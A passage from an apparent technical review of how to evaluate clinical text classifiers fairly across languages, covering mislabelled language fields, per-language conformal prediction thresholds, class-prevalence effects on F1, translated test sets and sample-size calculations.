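The type of note can also affect performance. Chinthala, Shaban-Nejad and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fairness and Generalizability of Large Language Models for Social Isolation Extraction*, used a language model to find mentions of social isolation in patients' records. Differences in its performance came largely from the context in which staff wrote the notes, not from the patients' characteristics. If nurses write more of the notes for one language group and doctors write more for the other,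 an evaluator should compare the groups within each type of note.

Leaving out patients whose language is unknown, as Zhang and colleagues did, may remove some of the sickest patients. In the severity score study, patients whose language was unknown made up 0.5% of the total, but 23.1% of them died in intensive care, the highest rate of any group. Some may have been too ill to answer questions when they arrived.

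### Errors in the recorded language

The language field may be wrong even when it is filled in. In *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record*, Ford, Bodley and colleagues (2025) checked the field at three Toronto hospitals where staff must ask about language at registration. In June and July 2024, they asked 323 patients, or the people who made decisions for them, which language the patient preferred for discussing health care.

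| Answer when asked | Recorded as English | Recorded as another language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 192 | 7 | 199 |
| Another language | 38 | 86 | 124 |
| Total | 230 | 93 | 323 |

The records were right for 86% of all patients but identified only 69% of those who preferred a language other than English. Of the 93 patients whose records listed another language, 86 did not prefer English (92%, though the paper gives 95%). The share of patients preferring another language whom the records identify varies greatly between hospitals. Ford and colleagues cite an earlier audit of two other Toronto hospitals, where it was 81% at one and 12% at the other.

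These errors mix the two groups, which usually makes a gap between them look smaller. Suppose all 323 patients have an urgent condition, and a classifier detects it for 80% of those who prefer English and 70% of those who prefer another language. The true gap in recall is 10 points. The 230 patients recorded as preferring English include 38 who prefer another language, so their measured recall is (192 × 80% + 38 × 70%) / 230, or 78.3%. The 93 patients recorded as preferring another language include 7 who prefer English, so their measured recall is (7 × 80% + 86 × 70%) / 93, or 70.8%. The measured gap is therefore 7.6 points.

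In general, if the errors in the language field are unrelated to whether the classifier gets a patient right:

measured gap = true gap × (share of recorded English speakers who prefer English + share of those recorded under another language who prefer another language − 1)

Here the multiplier is 0.835 + 0.925 − 1, or 0.76. If a hospital identified only 12% of the patients who preferred another language, with everything else the same, the 10-point gap would be measured as about 3 points. A smaller minority also shrinks the measured gap, even if the records are as accurate as in Toronto. If only 5% of patients preferred another language, nearly half of those recorded as doing so would prefer English, and the measured gap would be about 5 points.

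Ford and colleagues conclude that research probably underestimates differences between language groups. That is a reasonable default, but whether it holds depends on which patients have the wrong language recorded. The next table keeps the Toronto counts and changes only the classifier's recall for the 38 patients wrongly recorded as English speakers. Recall remains 80% for patients who prefer English and 70% for the 86 correctly recorded under another language.

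| Recall for the 38 patients | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
| 70% | 10.0 points | 7.6 points |
| 60% | 13.1 points | 5.9 points |

In the first row, the 38 patients might speak good English and give histories as complete as other patients'. Leaving them out of the minority group makes the gap look larger than it is. In the last row, the staff might have overestimated their English, a mistake that *Emergency department care experiences of patients with a migration history* reports among clinicians. Nobody calls an interpreter for them, so their notes are the least complete, and counting them as English speakers hides more than half of the gap.

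A hospital can find out which case applies by asking a sample of its patients, as Ford and colleagues did, and comparing the classifier's results for those with correct and incorrect records. It should also check who had an interpreter, since two patients who prefer Tamil may give very different histories if only one has an interpreter. The notes may not include this. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* describes an Australian study in which staff documented an interpreter in only one of 78 emergency visits. Linares and colleagues counted interpreter sessions from the hospital's billing records, and an evaluator could use such records to compare patients with and without an interpreter.

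## Confidence thresholds that fail in some languages

The orthopaedic system that Ali and colleagues tested sends a note to staff if the model's confidence is below 60%, and the selective routing of maternal health messages needs a similar cut-off. A hand-picked cut-off does not guarantee a limit on errors, because a model with 60% confidence can be right far less than 60% of the time. Split conformal prediction instead calculates the cut-off from labelled examples in a way that limits the number of wrong automatic labels.

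### From scores to a threshold

The user first chooses an acceptable error rate, alpha. The method then has five steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled texts that the classifier did not see in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each text a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class. A high score means that the classifier thought the right answer unlikely.
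3. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up. Call this score *q*.
4. For a new text, form a prediction set of every class with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
5. Accept the label if the set holds exactly one class. Otherwise, defer the text to a person.

Suppose a clinic has nine labelled messages and chooses an alpha of 20%, so *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The eighth smallest is 0.70, so a class needs a probability of at least 30% to enter the set.

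| New message | Emergency | Routine | Unclear | Prediction set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 85% | 7% | Routine | Accepted as routine |
| Second | 62% | 33% | 5% | Emergency, routine | Deferred |

Coverage is how often the true class lies in the prediction set. If a new message comes from the same source as the nine calibration messages, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The score therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set contains the true class. This coverage holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong, though a poor classifier will produce large sets and defer most messages.

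An automatic label can be wrong only if the set misses the true class, so texts with wrong automatic labels make up at most a share alpha of all texts, accepted and deferred together. If alpha is 10% and the system accepts only 20% of texts, half of the accepted labels could be wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over the mix of languages in the calibration set. Suppose the six lowest scores in the example came from English messages and the three highest from Swahili ones. The threshold of 0.70 then covers all six English messages but only two of the three Swahili ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends running the procedure separately for each group that needs its own guarantee, which here means calculating a separate *q* for each language.

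### One threshold for many African languages

In September 2026, Vangala and Vangala, in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, compared a single confidence threshold pooled across languages with a separate threshold for each language. They used African-language news articles and tweets, not clinical text. The news articles are in 16 languages and are classified into seven topics. The tweets are classified into three sentiment classes and cover 12 languages with training data, plus Oromo and Tigrinya, which have none. For each task, the study used one simple model for all languages, based on counts of words and short strings of letters.

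With an alpha of 10%, the pooled threshold gave 90.2% coverage over all the news articles, close to the 90% target. But coverage was only 77.5% in Somali and 83.7% in Tigrinya, compared with 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. For the tweets, coverage was more than two percentage points below the target in seven of the 12 languages with training data. The table's last column is calculated from the other two results.

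| Texts | Threshold | Deferred | Automatic labels that were right | Wrong automatic labels per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali news | Pooled | 9.5% | 79.5% | 186 |
| Somali news | Somali only | 42.9% | 94.4% | 32 |
| Oromo tweets | Pooled | 90.7% | 33.8% | 62 |
| Tigrinya tweets | Pooled | 83.2% | 37.6% | 105 |

Separate thresholds brought coverage in every language to between 89% and 91%. In Somali, staff would have to read 334 more articles per 1,000. The system would have labelled 154 of these wrongly and 180 correctly, so more than half of the extra reading would gain nothing. If the aim is only to keep wrong labels below 100 per 1,000, the Somali threshold is stricter than necessary. A threshold between the shared one and the Somali one would probably achieve that while sending fewer articles to staff.

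In the two languages without training data, automatic labels were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing among three classes. The Oromo results still stayed within the promised limit of 100 wrong labels per 1,000 texts, because the system deferred nine tweets in ten. Evaluators should therefore report the accuracy of accepted labels in each language as well as coverage. When Oromo and Tigrinya had their own thresholds, both had 90% coverage, but the system deferred at least 95% of the tweets, so people would have to label nearly all of them.

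The total amount of review changed little, but it shifted between languages. Deferral rose from 6.6% to 10.1% for news and fell from 59.4% to 58.4% for tweets. With separate thresholds, the system deferred about 85% of tweets in Amharic and Xitsonga but only 35% in Igbo. A health service with similar rates would need to hire enough Amharic readers to handle most of its Amharic messages. If it assigned reviewers by total message volume, Amharic speakers would wait longest. Vangala and Vangala recommend planning staff time separately for each language and treating a high deferral rate as a reason to collect more training data.

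They attribute the gap between the two kinds of threshold to the calibration step, not the model. But the size of the gap must also depend on the model, because a model with similar scores in every language would need similar thresholds. A stronger model could well show a smaller gap than this deliberately cheap one.

### How many labels, and from where

Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough. Average coverage was already 90.4% with 20 examples, but coverage in an individual deployment could be far from that average. The standard deviation was 6 points with 20 examples, 3 with 100 and 2 with 200.

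These figures match the formula Angelopoulos and Bates give for the spread. By that formula, a clinic that calibrates on 100 examples has a 95% chance of true coverage between about 84% and 95%. That range is acceptable for many uses. To stay within about two points of 90%, a clinic would need around 1,000 examples, which are hard to find in most languages.

The examples also have to resemble the texts the system will receive. When the researchers calibrated on the tweets' official development set and tested on the official test set, overall coverage fell to 87.9%. Even with separate thresholds, coverage was 79.8% in Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% in both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. Mixing the two sets and splitting them at random brought coverage in all three back to 90%, so the original sets must have differed. A maternal health service would run the same risk if it calibrated on Hindi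 messages in Devanagari and then received mostly romanised ones.

### Correct answers sent to staff

A threshold can also affect languages unequally even when nearly all the accepted labels are right. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages and accepted any label with a probability of at least 90%. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

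| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 59% | 36% |
| Accepted labels that were wrong | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Requests deferred although the label was right, as a share of all requests | 22% | 32% |

The model's confidence was lower in Swahili, even for correct predictions. This problem was not visible in the calibration error, which differed from the English figure by at most 1.8 points in any language.

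Yao and colleagues then applied Vangala and Vangala's method to GPT-6 Luna's answers on a smaller set of 150 requests per language. Separate thresholds raised average coverage to at least 91% in every language, but the acceptance rate fell from 27% to 7% in Swahili while rising from 53% to 56% in English. This is partly because the model rounds its probabilities to two decimals. In most languages the threshold included any class with a probability of 1% or more, so the system could accept a label only if all 58 other classes rounded to zero. A different scoring rule widened the gap between English and the lowest language much less.

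Translating the requests into English first worked better. At the 90% cut-off, the acceptance rate for Swahili rose from 36% to 58%, though the share of accepted labels that were wrong also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%. The Swahili requests had been translated from English, which could make them unusually easy to translate back. But translation also helped with requests that speakers of five African languages had written themselves, raising the acceptance rate from 60% to 78% and accuracy from 84% to 89%.

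A service that wants a stronger guarantee, such as 90% confidence that no more than 5% of accepted labels are wrong, needs more labeled examples. With 300 per language, a statistical test could certify such a threshold in only 11% of attempts for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 63% and 55% for the other two models.

The closest thing to a clinical test across languages uses medical exam questions. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) set a separate threshold for each language to produce sets of answers that should include the correct one for 90% of questions. The share that did was within 0.6 points of that target in both languages. For the stronger of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, the set held a single answer for 23% of English questions and 5% of Arabic ones. Those single answers were right 87% of the time in English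 and 78% in Arabic. Both figures are below 90% because the guarantee applies to all questions together, not to the single-answer ones alone. The English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so the gap may not be due to language. Hospitals would still need to test such thresholds on their own notes.

### Emergencies and other rare classes

Setting a separate threshold for each language guarantees coverage only on average over the classes in that language. If 5% of Somali messages are emergencies, a system could cover none of the emergencies and 95% of the other messages, and still reach just over 90% coverage overall.

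In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to predict from English intensive care notes whether patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital. Coverage was 90.4% overall, but 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for those who survived. The model predicted death for nearly everyone, so coverage here was lower for the less urgent class.

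Patients who died made up half of the researchers' balanced data, but 19.3% of the original group. If coverage within each class stayed the same, overall coverage in the original group would be 0.193 × 99.7% + 0.807 × 81.1%, or about 85%. A threshold that meets its target on a balanced test set can therefore miss it on a hospital's real mix of patients.

Calibrating each class separately fixes this in principle. A class enters the prediction set if its probability passes a threshold calculated only from texts that truly belong to it. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) points out that a class with fewer than 1/alpha − 1 calibration examples has too few to compute a threshold. With an alpha of 10%, the minimum is nine. Below that, the class must be in every set to keep the guarantee. If that class is "emergency", the system can never accept a routine label, so every routine message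 goes to staff.

Stable coverage would require far more than nine labelled emergencies in each language. If 2% of messages are emergencies, a service would have to label about 5,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 emergencies in one language, and about 30,000 to find 100 in each of six languages. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) reduces the number of labels needed by grouping classes and calibrating one threshold per group. A service could group similar languages in the same way, but the guarantee would then hold only on average across the languages in each group.

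### Identifying the language

The system can apply the Somali threshold only if it identifies the message as Somali. Software that identifies languages is least reliable on the kinds of text patients often send. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) notes that leading systems perform poorly on informal text and messages that mix languages.

*CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) tested four widely used language identification systems on Russian, Bulgarian and other Slavic text converted from Cyrillic to Latin letters. Three of them had an F1 of zero on all the converted text, although they were nearly perfect on the original. The study did not include romanised Hindi, but a service that receives it should check that its system recognises it as Hindi before relying on a Hindi threshold.

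Language detection can also confuse similar languages. One system labeled 91% of sentences that are valid in both Czech and Slovak as Czech. A clinic using it would apply the Czech threshold to many short Slovak messages. Asking patients for their language, as Kenya's PROMPTS service does, avoids some of these errors, but people don't always write in the language they chose. Sending messages to staff when the language is uncertain is safer, but gives staff more messages to review.

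### When deferral widens the gap

Deferring doubtful cases usually raises average accuracy, but the benefit can go mainly to groups for which the classifier is already accurate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. On a sentence-pair task, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On a photograph task, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system deferred more cases, because the model was often most confident when it was wrong.

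The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't reliably help them, since the model may assign high confidence to a wrong "healthy" label when there is no tube. A classifier that had learned to associate a language with a common diagnosis could make the same kind of confident error.

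Deferral doesn't always widen accuracy gaps. In the orthopaedic notes, it slightly narrowed the gap between English and Punjabi. Jones and colleagues also found that deferral helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. Improving the classifier in its weakest languages is therefore a better first step than adjusting its thresholds.

The gap can also widen after a case reaches a person. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised trials in which people saw prediction sets while doing classification tasks. The sets improved people's accuracy less evenly across groups when every group had equal coverage than when a single pooled threshold was used. Equal coverage requires larger sets for the harder groups, and a long list of possible classes helps a person less than a short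 one. The paper recommends making the sets equal in size across groups instead. That makes sense when a person checks every case, but for labels that nobody checks, it could bring back the low coverage that the pooled threshold gave Somali.

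## Telling a model's failure from a difference in the data

A classifier may score lower in one language because it handles that language less well or because the test texts differ between languages. Which explanation the researchers can rule out depends on how they collected the texts.

### What each design rules out

| Design | Examples | Explanations ruled out | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|---|
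| The same texts in every language | Symptom posts (Jannah and colleagues), medical questions (*HealMed*) | Different cases, different class mix | Poor or unnatural translation, labels that fit only the original wording |
| Each language's own texts, with one set of labels | WhatsApp messages (Khullar and colleagues), orthopaedic notes (Ali and colleagues) | Translation errors, different tasks | Different class mix, harder cases, uneven labelling |
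| A different dataset for each language | Posts about drug side effects | Very little | All of the above, plus different sources and labelling rules |
| The same prompt repeated in each language | The ambiguous headache case | Chance differences between runs | The wording of one translation, whether other cases behave the same way |

Some datasets mix these designs. In *A Dataset for Pharmacovigilance in German, French, and Japanese*, the German posts come from a patient forum, the Japanese ones from Twitter and a question-and-answer site, and the French texts are translations of German posts. An evaluator could compare French with German on the same content, but neither with Japanese. The team also picked 100 French texts for detailed annotation because they all contained side effects, so an evaluator could not measure false alarms on them.

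Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether a failure comes from the model or the translation. Thirty runs of one Japanese prompt show how the model usually responds to that prompt, but if the translator chose an odd word, that word is in the prompt on all thirty runs.

Researchers can rule out more explanations for a gap by combining two designs. Khullar and colleagues compared native-script messages with romanised ones, and also converted the romanised messages to native script. In the revised version of their study, GPT-4o had a weighted F1 of 78.5 on native-script messages, 75.9 on romanised messages, and 80.1 on the romanised messages after conversion. If conversion changed only the script, the effect of script would be about 4 points, which is larger than the raw gap of 2.6 points because the romanised messages were otherwise slightly easier.

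### A gap from prevalence alone

The false-positive rate is the share of notes outside a class that the system wrongly puts in it. Suppose a system has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 in two languages, but 20% of notes are positive in one and 2% in the other. The results for 1,000 notes in each language are as follows.

| | 20% positive | 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive notes found | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
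| False alarms | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Precision | 66.7% | 14.0% |
| F1, positive class | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 89.8% |

With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the general formula is:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f* + *p*)

As with the side-effect posts, F1 falls as prevalence falls, even though the system handles each class equally well in both languages. The other measures give conflicting rankings of the two languages, with accuracy and weighted F1 higher in the second.

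Something similar may have happened in *Assessment of the Cultural Nuances in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, a study of English and Spanish Facebook posts in a Texas county. GPT-4 labelled the posts by topic, with accuracies between 89% and 99% in English. It did better in Spanish on some topics, including education and statistics, and worse on others, including vaccine availability. The researchers suggest that some topics were missing from the Spanish posts, so the model could score well by recognising their absence. Recall for each topic would show whether the model could also find it when it was present.

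### Recomputing scores for a common class mix

The simplest remedy is to compare recall and false-positive rates instead of F1. An evaluator who needs F1 or precision can recompute them as if every language had the same class mix:

1. For each language, turn each row of the confusion matrix into shares, so that it gives the percentage of texts in a true class that received each label.
2. Choose one class mix for all languages.
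3. Multiply each row by its class's share in that mix.
4. Calculate precision and F1 from the new table.

The next table does this for emergencies in the maternal health messages. It uses Khullar and colleagues' average rates for four models and leaves out the rare "insufficient information" class.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 if a third are emergencies | F1 if 5% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
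| English | 68.1% | 2.5% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Native script | 66.8% | 3.8% | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Romanised | 65.4% | 7.4% | 0.73 | 0.43 |

The gap between English and romanised messages is 6 points with the first mix and 20 with the second. Both figures are correct, and they differ because false alarms lower F1 more when emergencies are rare, and romanised messages produce three times as many false alarms as English ones. The evaluator should state which mix they used, and preferably choose one close to what the service receives.

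With several classes, the recalculation needs every row of the confusion matrix. Suppose a system labels 10% of hip notes and 1% of all other non-spinal notes as spinal, in every language. With the class mix in Ali and colleagues' natural dataset, the system's false-positive rate for spinal notes would be 6% in English and 2% in Punjabi, because hip notes are common in English and rare in Punjabi. Comparing only these two rates would wrongly suggest that the system handles the two languages differently.

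The method assumes that texts in the same class differ between languages only in the language they are written in. If emergencies in one language mostly involve heavy bleeding and those in another mostly involve vague pain, recall will differ, and adjusting the class mix won't remove that difference. The method also assumes that the system's behaviour within each class doesn't depend on how common the class is, which may be untrue even of a very good classifier.

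### Why the best possible classifier can still have a gap

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness. It analyses the best possible predictor, which outputs the true probability of each class given its input. This predictor still makes mistakes when the input fits more than one class, and its error rate usually differs between groups.

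About 3% of the English orthopaedic notes, for example, and 56% of the Punjabi ones are spinal. Suppose that spinal notes describe the same symptoms in the same proportions in both languages, and that non-spinal notes do too. The symptom proportions below are invented.

| What the note describes | Share of spinal notes | Share of other notes | Chance that it is spinal, English | Chance that it is spinal, Punjabi |
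|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signs of a spinal problem | 60% | 1% | 65% | 99% |
| Ambiguous signs | 30% | 19% | 5% | 67% |
| Signs of another problem | 10% | 80% | 0.4% | 14% |

A classifier makes the fewest errors if it labels a note spinal whenever the probability that it is spinal is above 50%. Under this rule, it labels only the notes with clear signs as spinal in English, but also the ambiguous ones in Punjabi. Recall is 60% in English and 90% in Punjabi, the false-positive rates are 1% and 20%, and accuracy is 97.8% and 85.6%. No classifier with the same information could be more accurate in either language.

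Recomputing these scores for a common class mix would leave a gap, because the classifier treats the same symptoms differently in the two languages. A clinic might reasonably object, since English speakers with ambiguous signs are more likely to be missed. It could set a lower threshold for English, but this would cause more false alarms.

A classifier doesn't need a language label to behave this way, because the script of the note reveals the language. Pfohl and colleagues point out that when the input almost completely identifies the group, the best single model behaves like a separate best model for each group. This is unusual for data such as age and income but normal for text in different languages.

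### Predicting which scores will differ

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to predict which measures should differ between groups. The first step is to decide whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In clinical text, this depends on where the labels come from. If annotators label messages by written rules, the text determines the label. If the label is a diagnosis confirmed by a scan, the illness came first and shaped what the patient said.

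| Direction | Difference between languages | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Illness shapes text | The illness is more common in one language (label shift) | Recall and false-positive rates are equal if the classifier makes no use of the language, but precision and F1 differ |
| Illness shapes text | Patients describe the same illness differently (presentation shift) | Recall and false-positive rates can differ even with equal prevalence |
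| Text determines label | People write about different things, but the rules are the same (covariate shift) | The best classifier's confidence is equally reliable in both languages, but recall and precision can differ |
| Text determines label | The content is the same, but annotators apply different rules (outcome shift) | A classifier that ignores the language has unreliable confidence in at least one language |

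Real datasets often combine several of these differences, but an evaluator can still use the table to check a proposed explanation. For example, if prevalence alone caused a gap in F1 between two languages, and the classifier makes no use of the language, recall should be equal in both. If recall differs by 20 points, prevalence can't be the whole explanation.

### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues also propose a test of whether a measured difference, such as class mix, accounts for a gap. To test this for Punjabi accuracy, the evaluator pools the notes in all languages and gives each note a weight equal to the share of its class that is in Punjabi. Spinal notes get a weight of 0.91 and hip notes 0.04. The weighted pool then has the same class mix as the Punjabi notes, and the evaluator calculates:

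difference = accuracy on Punjabi notes − weighted accuracy on all notes

If class mix accounts for the gap, the difference should be close to zero. The same procedure works for other features, such as the length of the note or the department that wrote it.

But a result near zero doesn't mean that the classifier works. The program described earlier, which recognises only the script, labels every Punjabi note "spinal" and every English or Hindi note "hip". Its accuracy on the Punjabi notes is 56.4%, and its weighted accuracy on all notes is 56.0%. For English, the figures are 53.9% and 54.2%. The test therefore shows almost no difference, even though the program misses every spinal note in English. Because 91% of all spinal notes are Punjabi, the weighted pool consists largely of the program's Punjabi results. Applying the test to spinal recall alone reveals the failure, since recall is 0%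 in English and 91% in the pool.

An evaluator comparing languages cannot control for everything in the text. No English note has the same text as a Punjabi note, so matching on the full text would compare each language only with itself, and the difference would always be zero. The evaluator has to match notes on features that exist in every language, such as the symptoms they mention, or use translations.

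Pfohl and colleagues checked their predictions on simulated data and on US census records, which they used to predict income and public health insurance. They didn't test text classifiers, so only the theory supports using the method on clinical notes.

### Gaps that adjustment can explain away

Pfohl and colleagues warn that their test can't always separate a poorly trained model from a real difference in the data. A bad classifier that treats the same input the same way in every group can pass the test. They also assume that the labels are unbiased and that accurate prediction serves each group's interests. A hospital would have to establish both for itself.

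Even a statistically sound adjustment can hide a problem that affects patients. In the earlier example with 2% prevalence, 98 of the system's 114 alerts are false. The low F1 comes from prevalence, but the nurses who read that language still spend most of their review time on false alerts and may start to ignore the true ones too.

Adjusting for the quality of the notes is even riskier. Notes can be less complete when there is a language barrier, as in the German ambulance records. Suppose a classifier misses more illness in patients who face a language barrier because their notes are less complete, and an evaluator compares only equally complete notes. The gap may vanish, and the developer can fairly say that the classifier treats equally complete notes the same. But these patients still don't get the same help as others with the same illness, because the classifier works from their less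 complete notes.

The best possible classifier is also limited by the information in the note. In the spinal example, asking one more question about the pain might show which ambiguous notes are spinal, but improving the model could not. An evaluation should therefore report the unadjusted gap first, as a measure of what patients experience, and use adjusted gaps to decide whether to change the classifier, the threshold or the way staff take histories.

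### Translated and natural test sets

Translation can change the scores on a parallel test set, and the *HealMed* team tried to measure by how much. They machine-translated 1,000 English items, most of them exam questions, statement pairs or questions from the public, into eight languages. Two medical experts fluent in English and the target language reviewed each translated item. The team then compared the models' scores on the translations before and after review, and subtracted any change in the English scores.

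The experts rated the machine translations at about 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy and fluency, and changed 4.8% of the words on average. Heavier editing didn't always have a larger apparent effect. In Zulu, the experts changed only 1.1% of the words, but accuracy on fixed-answer questions changed by an average of 5.8 points. In German, they changed 12.1% of the words, partly to correct formatting, and accuracy changed less.

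A few edits could have a large effect, since one changed medical term can decide a question, but some of the 5.8 points is probably noise. That figure averages the size of the shifts regardless of direction, so random rises and falls add up, whereas they can cancel out in the English comparison figure of 0.2 points. The average size of the English shifts would be a better guide to the noise, especially since four of the six datasets have only 75 questions per language, so one answer changes accuracy by 1.3 points.

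Translation is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 28.9 points lower in Zulu than in English and 15.4 points lower in Swahili. Revising the Swahili translations changed scores by 3.8 points. Thai is harder to judge because the gap was 5.9 points and revision changed scores by an average of 4.9. The Thai translations also came from a different system than the others.

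Even an accurate translation may not resemble what doctors write. The Thai clinician the team consulted keeps many technical terms in English because they have no standard Thai equivalent. The Japanese clinician prefers Japanese for most terms but keeps English for many laboratory tests and scans. A test set that translates everything could therefore make Thai notes seem harder to classify than they are, or leave out the mixture of languages that a hospital's classifier has to handle. The researchers base this on only a few clinicians. The problem may be greater with patients' own words, such as *sipon*, which means both a cold and a runny nose in Filipino.

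Scoring can also differ between languages. For open-ended questions, the team used GPT-5.5 to grade the answers and had medical experts grade a sample of 45 in each of three languages. The experts gave Japanese answers an average of 4.68 out of 5 and Thai answers 3.84, a gap of 0.84 points. GPT-5.5 gave them 3.93 and 3.85, a gap of 0.08. Different experts graded each language, so those who graded Thai may have been stricter. Either way, a study's conclusion about Thai would depend on which kind of grader it used.

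The language in which a test was first written may also affect the gap. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models in 12 languages. On questions first written in English, models did significantly worse in most other languages than in English. On questions first written in Spanish, the differences between Spanish and other well-resourced languages were notably smaller. Translation may therefore account for part of English's lead. But the two comparisons use different questions, and most models know English best, so the gaps against English should be larger than those against Spanish even if translation had no effect. Models did much worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu in both comparisons.

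### Where the cases agree and disagree

In the studies that published enough detail to tell, the gaps come mostly from a few classes or types of error, such as hay fever in the symptom posts and routine questions labelled "insufficient information" in the maternal health messages.

Results for English differ between studies. In *HealMed*, scores were higher on average in English than in every translated language, and GPT-5 scored higher on the symptom posts in English than in any other language except Japanese. English had no such lead in texts that people wrote in their own languages, such as the WhatsApp messages and the balanced orthopaedic notes. Translation may lower scores in the other languages, or the messages and notes people write in English may be harder to classify. A hospital could test these explanations by having bilingual staff translate a sample of its notes in both directions,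 then comparing the model's results on each original and its translation.

Translating texts into English before classifying them also had mixed results. It raised accuracy on voice-assistant requests in five African languages. In Khullar and colleagues' revised study, it raised Qwen3-80B's score on romanised messages from 70.5 to 77.1 but lowered its score on native-script ones from 78.2 to 75.1. Translation seems to help most when a model has trouble reading the original text, and can lower scores when the model reads it without trouble.

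The researchers also give different causes for the gaps. Jannah and colleagues point to a lack of training text, Khullar and colleagues to script, and the study of stroke reports to differences in how hospitals write. They disagree partly because their study designs differ. Translated posts can't reveal differences in how hospitals write, because the content is the same in every language. Stroke reports from different hospitals can reveal those differences, but can't show how well the same system would have classified a Greek report if it had been written in Polish.

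## Designing a test by language and class

In the symptom study by Jannah and colleagues, GPT-5 found an average of 80.6% of the influenza posts, but each language had only 24 influenza posts. Before comparing languages on a rare class, an evaluator has to work out how many examples the comparison needs.

### How many texts a group needs

If a system has a recall of *r* on *n* positive texts, and the texts are independent of one another, then roughly:

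95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

A recall of 0.806 on 24 posts has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true recall in that language could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 96%. The other 616 posts in each language don't narrow this range, because they contain no cases of influenza.

This formula breaks down when recall is close to 0% or 100%. If a system found all 24 posts, the margin would be zero, which can't be right. The Wilson interval copes better with small samples:

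(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

It runs from 86% to 100% for a system that finds all 24 posts, and from 60% to 91% for one that finds 19.

Rearranging the first formula gives the number of positive texts needed for a chosen margin. The table assumes a recall of 80%. The last three columns show how many randomly chosen texts people would have to label in each language to find that many positives.

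| Margin of error | Positive texts | Texts to label if 19.2% are positive (runny nose) | Texts to label if 3.75% are positive (influenza) | Texts to label if 1% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 320 | 1,650 | 6,200 |
| 5 points | 246 | 1,280 | 6,560 | 24,600 |
| 3 points | 683 | 3,550 | 18,200 | 68,300 |

A five-point margin for influenza would therefore take about 6,600 texts per language, or nearly 79,000 for twelve languages. A team that uses translations could label 6,600 texts once, then translate the 246 positives and a sample of the negatives.

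Detecting a difference in recall between two languages takes more texts than measuring recall in one. An evaluator needs about 290 positive texts in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% recall in one and 70% in the other, at the usual 5% significance level. If recall in the second language is 75%, the evaluator needs about 1,090 in each.

Searching for positives by keyword takes less work, but it leaves out patients who describe a symptom in other words, and the classifier is most likely to miss those patients too. Labelling a larger share of flagged messages than of unflagged ones does little to make the recall estimate more precise. Suppose a system flags 300 of 10,000 messages, and staff find 180 emergencies among them. Staff also label 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged messages and find six more emergencies, which suggests that the system missed about 58. Estimated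 recall is 76%, but the estimate depends on those six messages, so true recall could be anywhere from 59% to 89%. Labelling 1,300 messages at random would have left about the same uncertainty.

Several notes from one patient also provide less information than the same number from different patients. If 246 positive notes come from 82 patients with three notes each, and the correlation between results for the same patient is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 123 independent notes, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 7.

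### The gap that chance produces

Papers that compare many languages often report the difference between the best and worst scores. Chance makes this gap look larger, and the effect grows with the number of languages.

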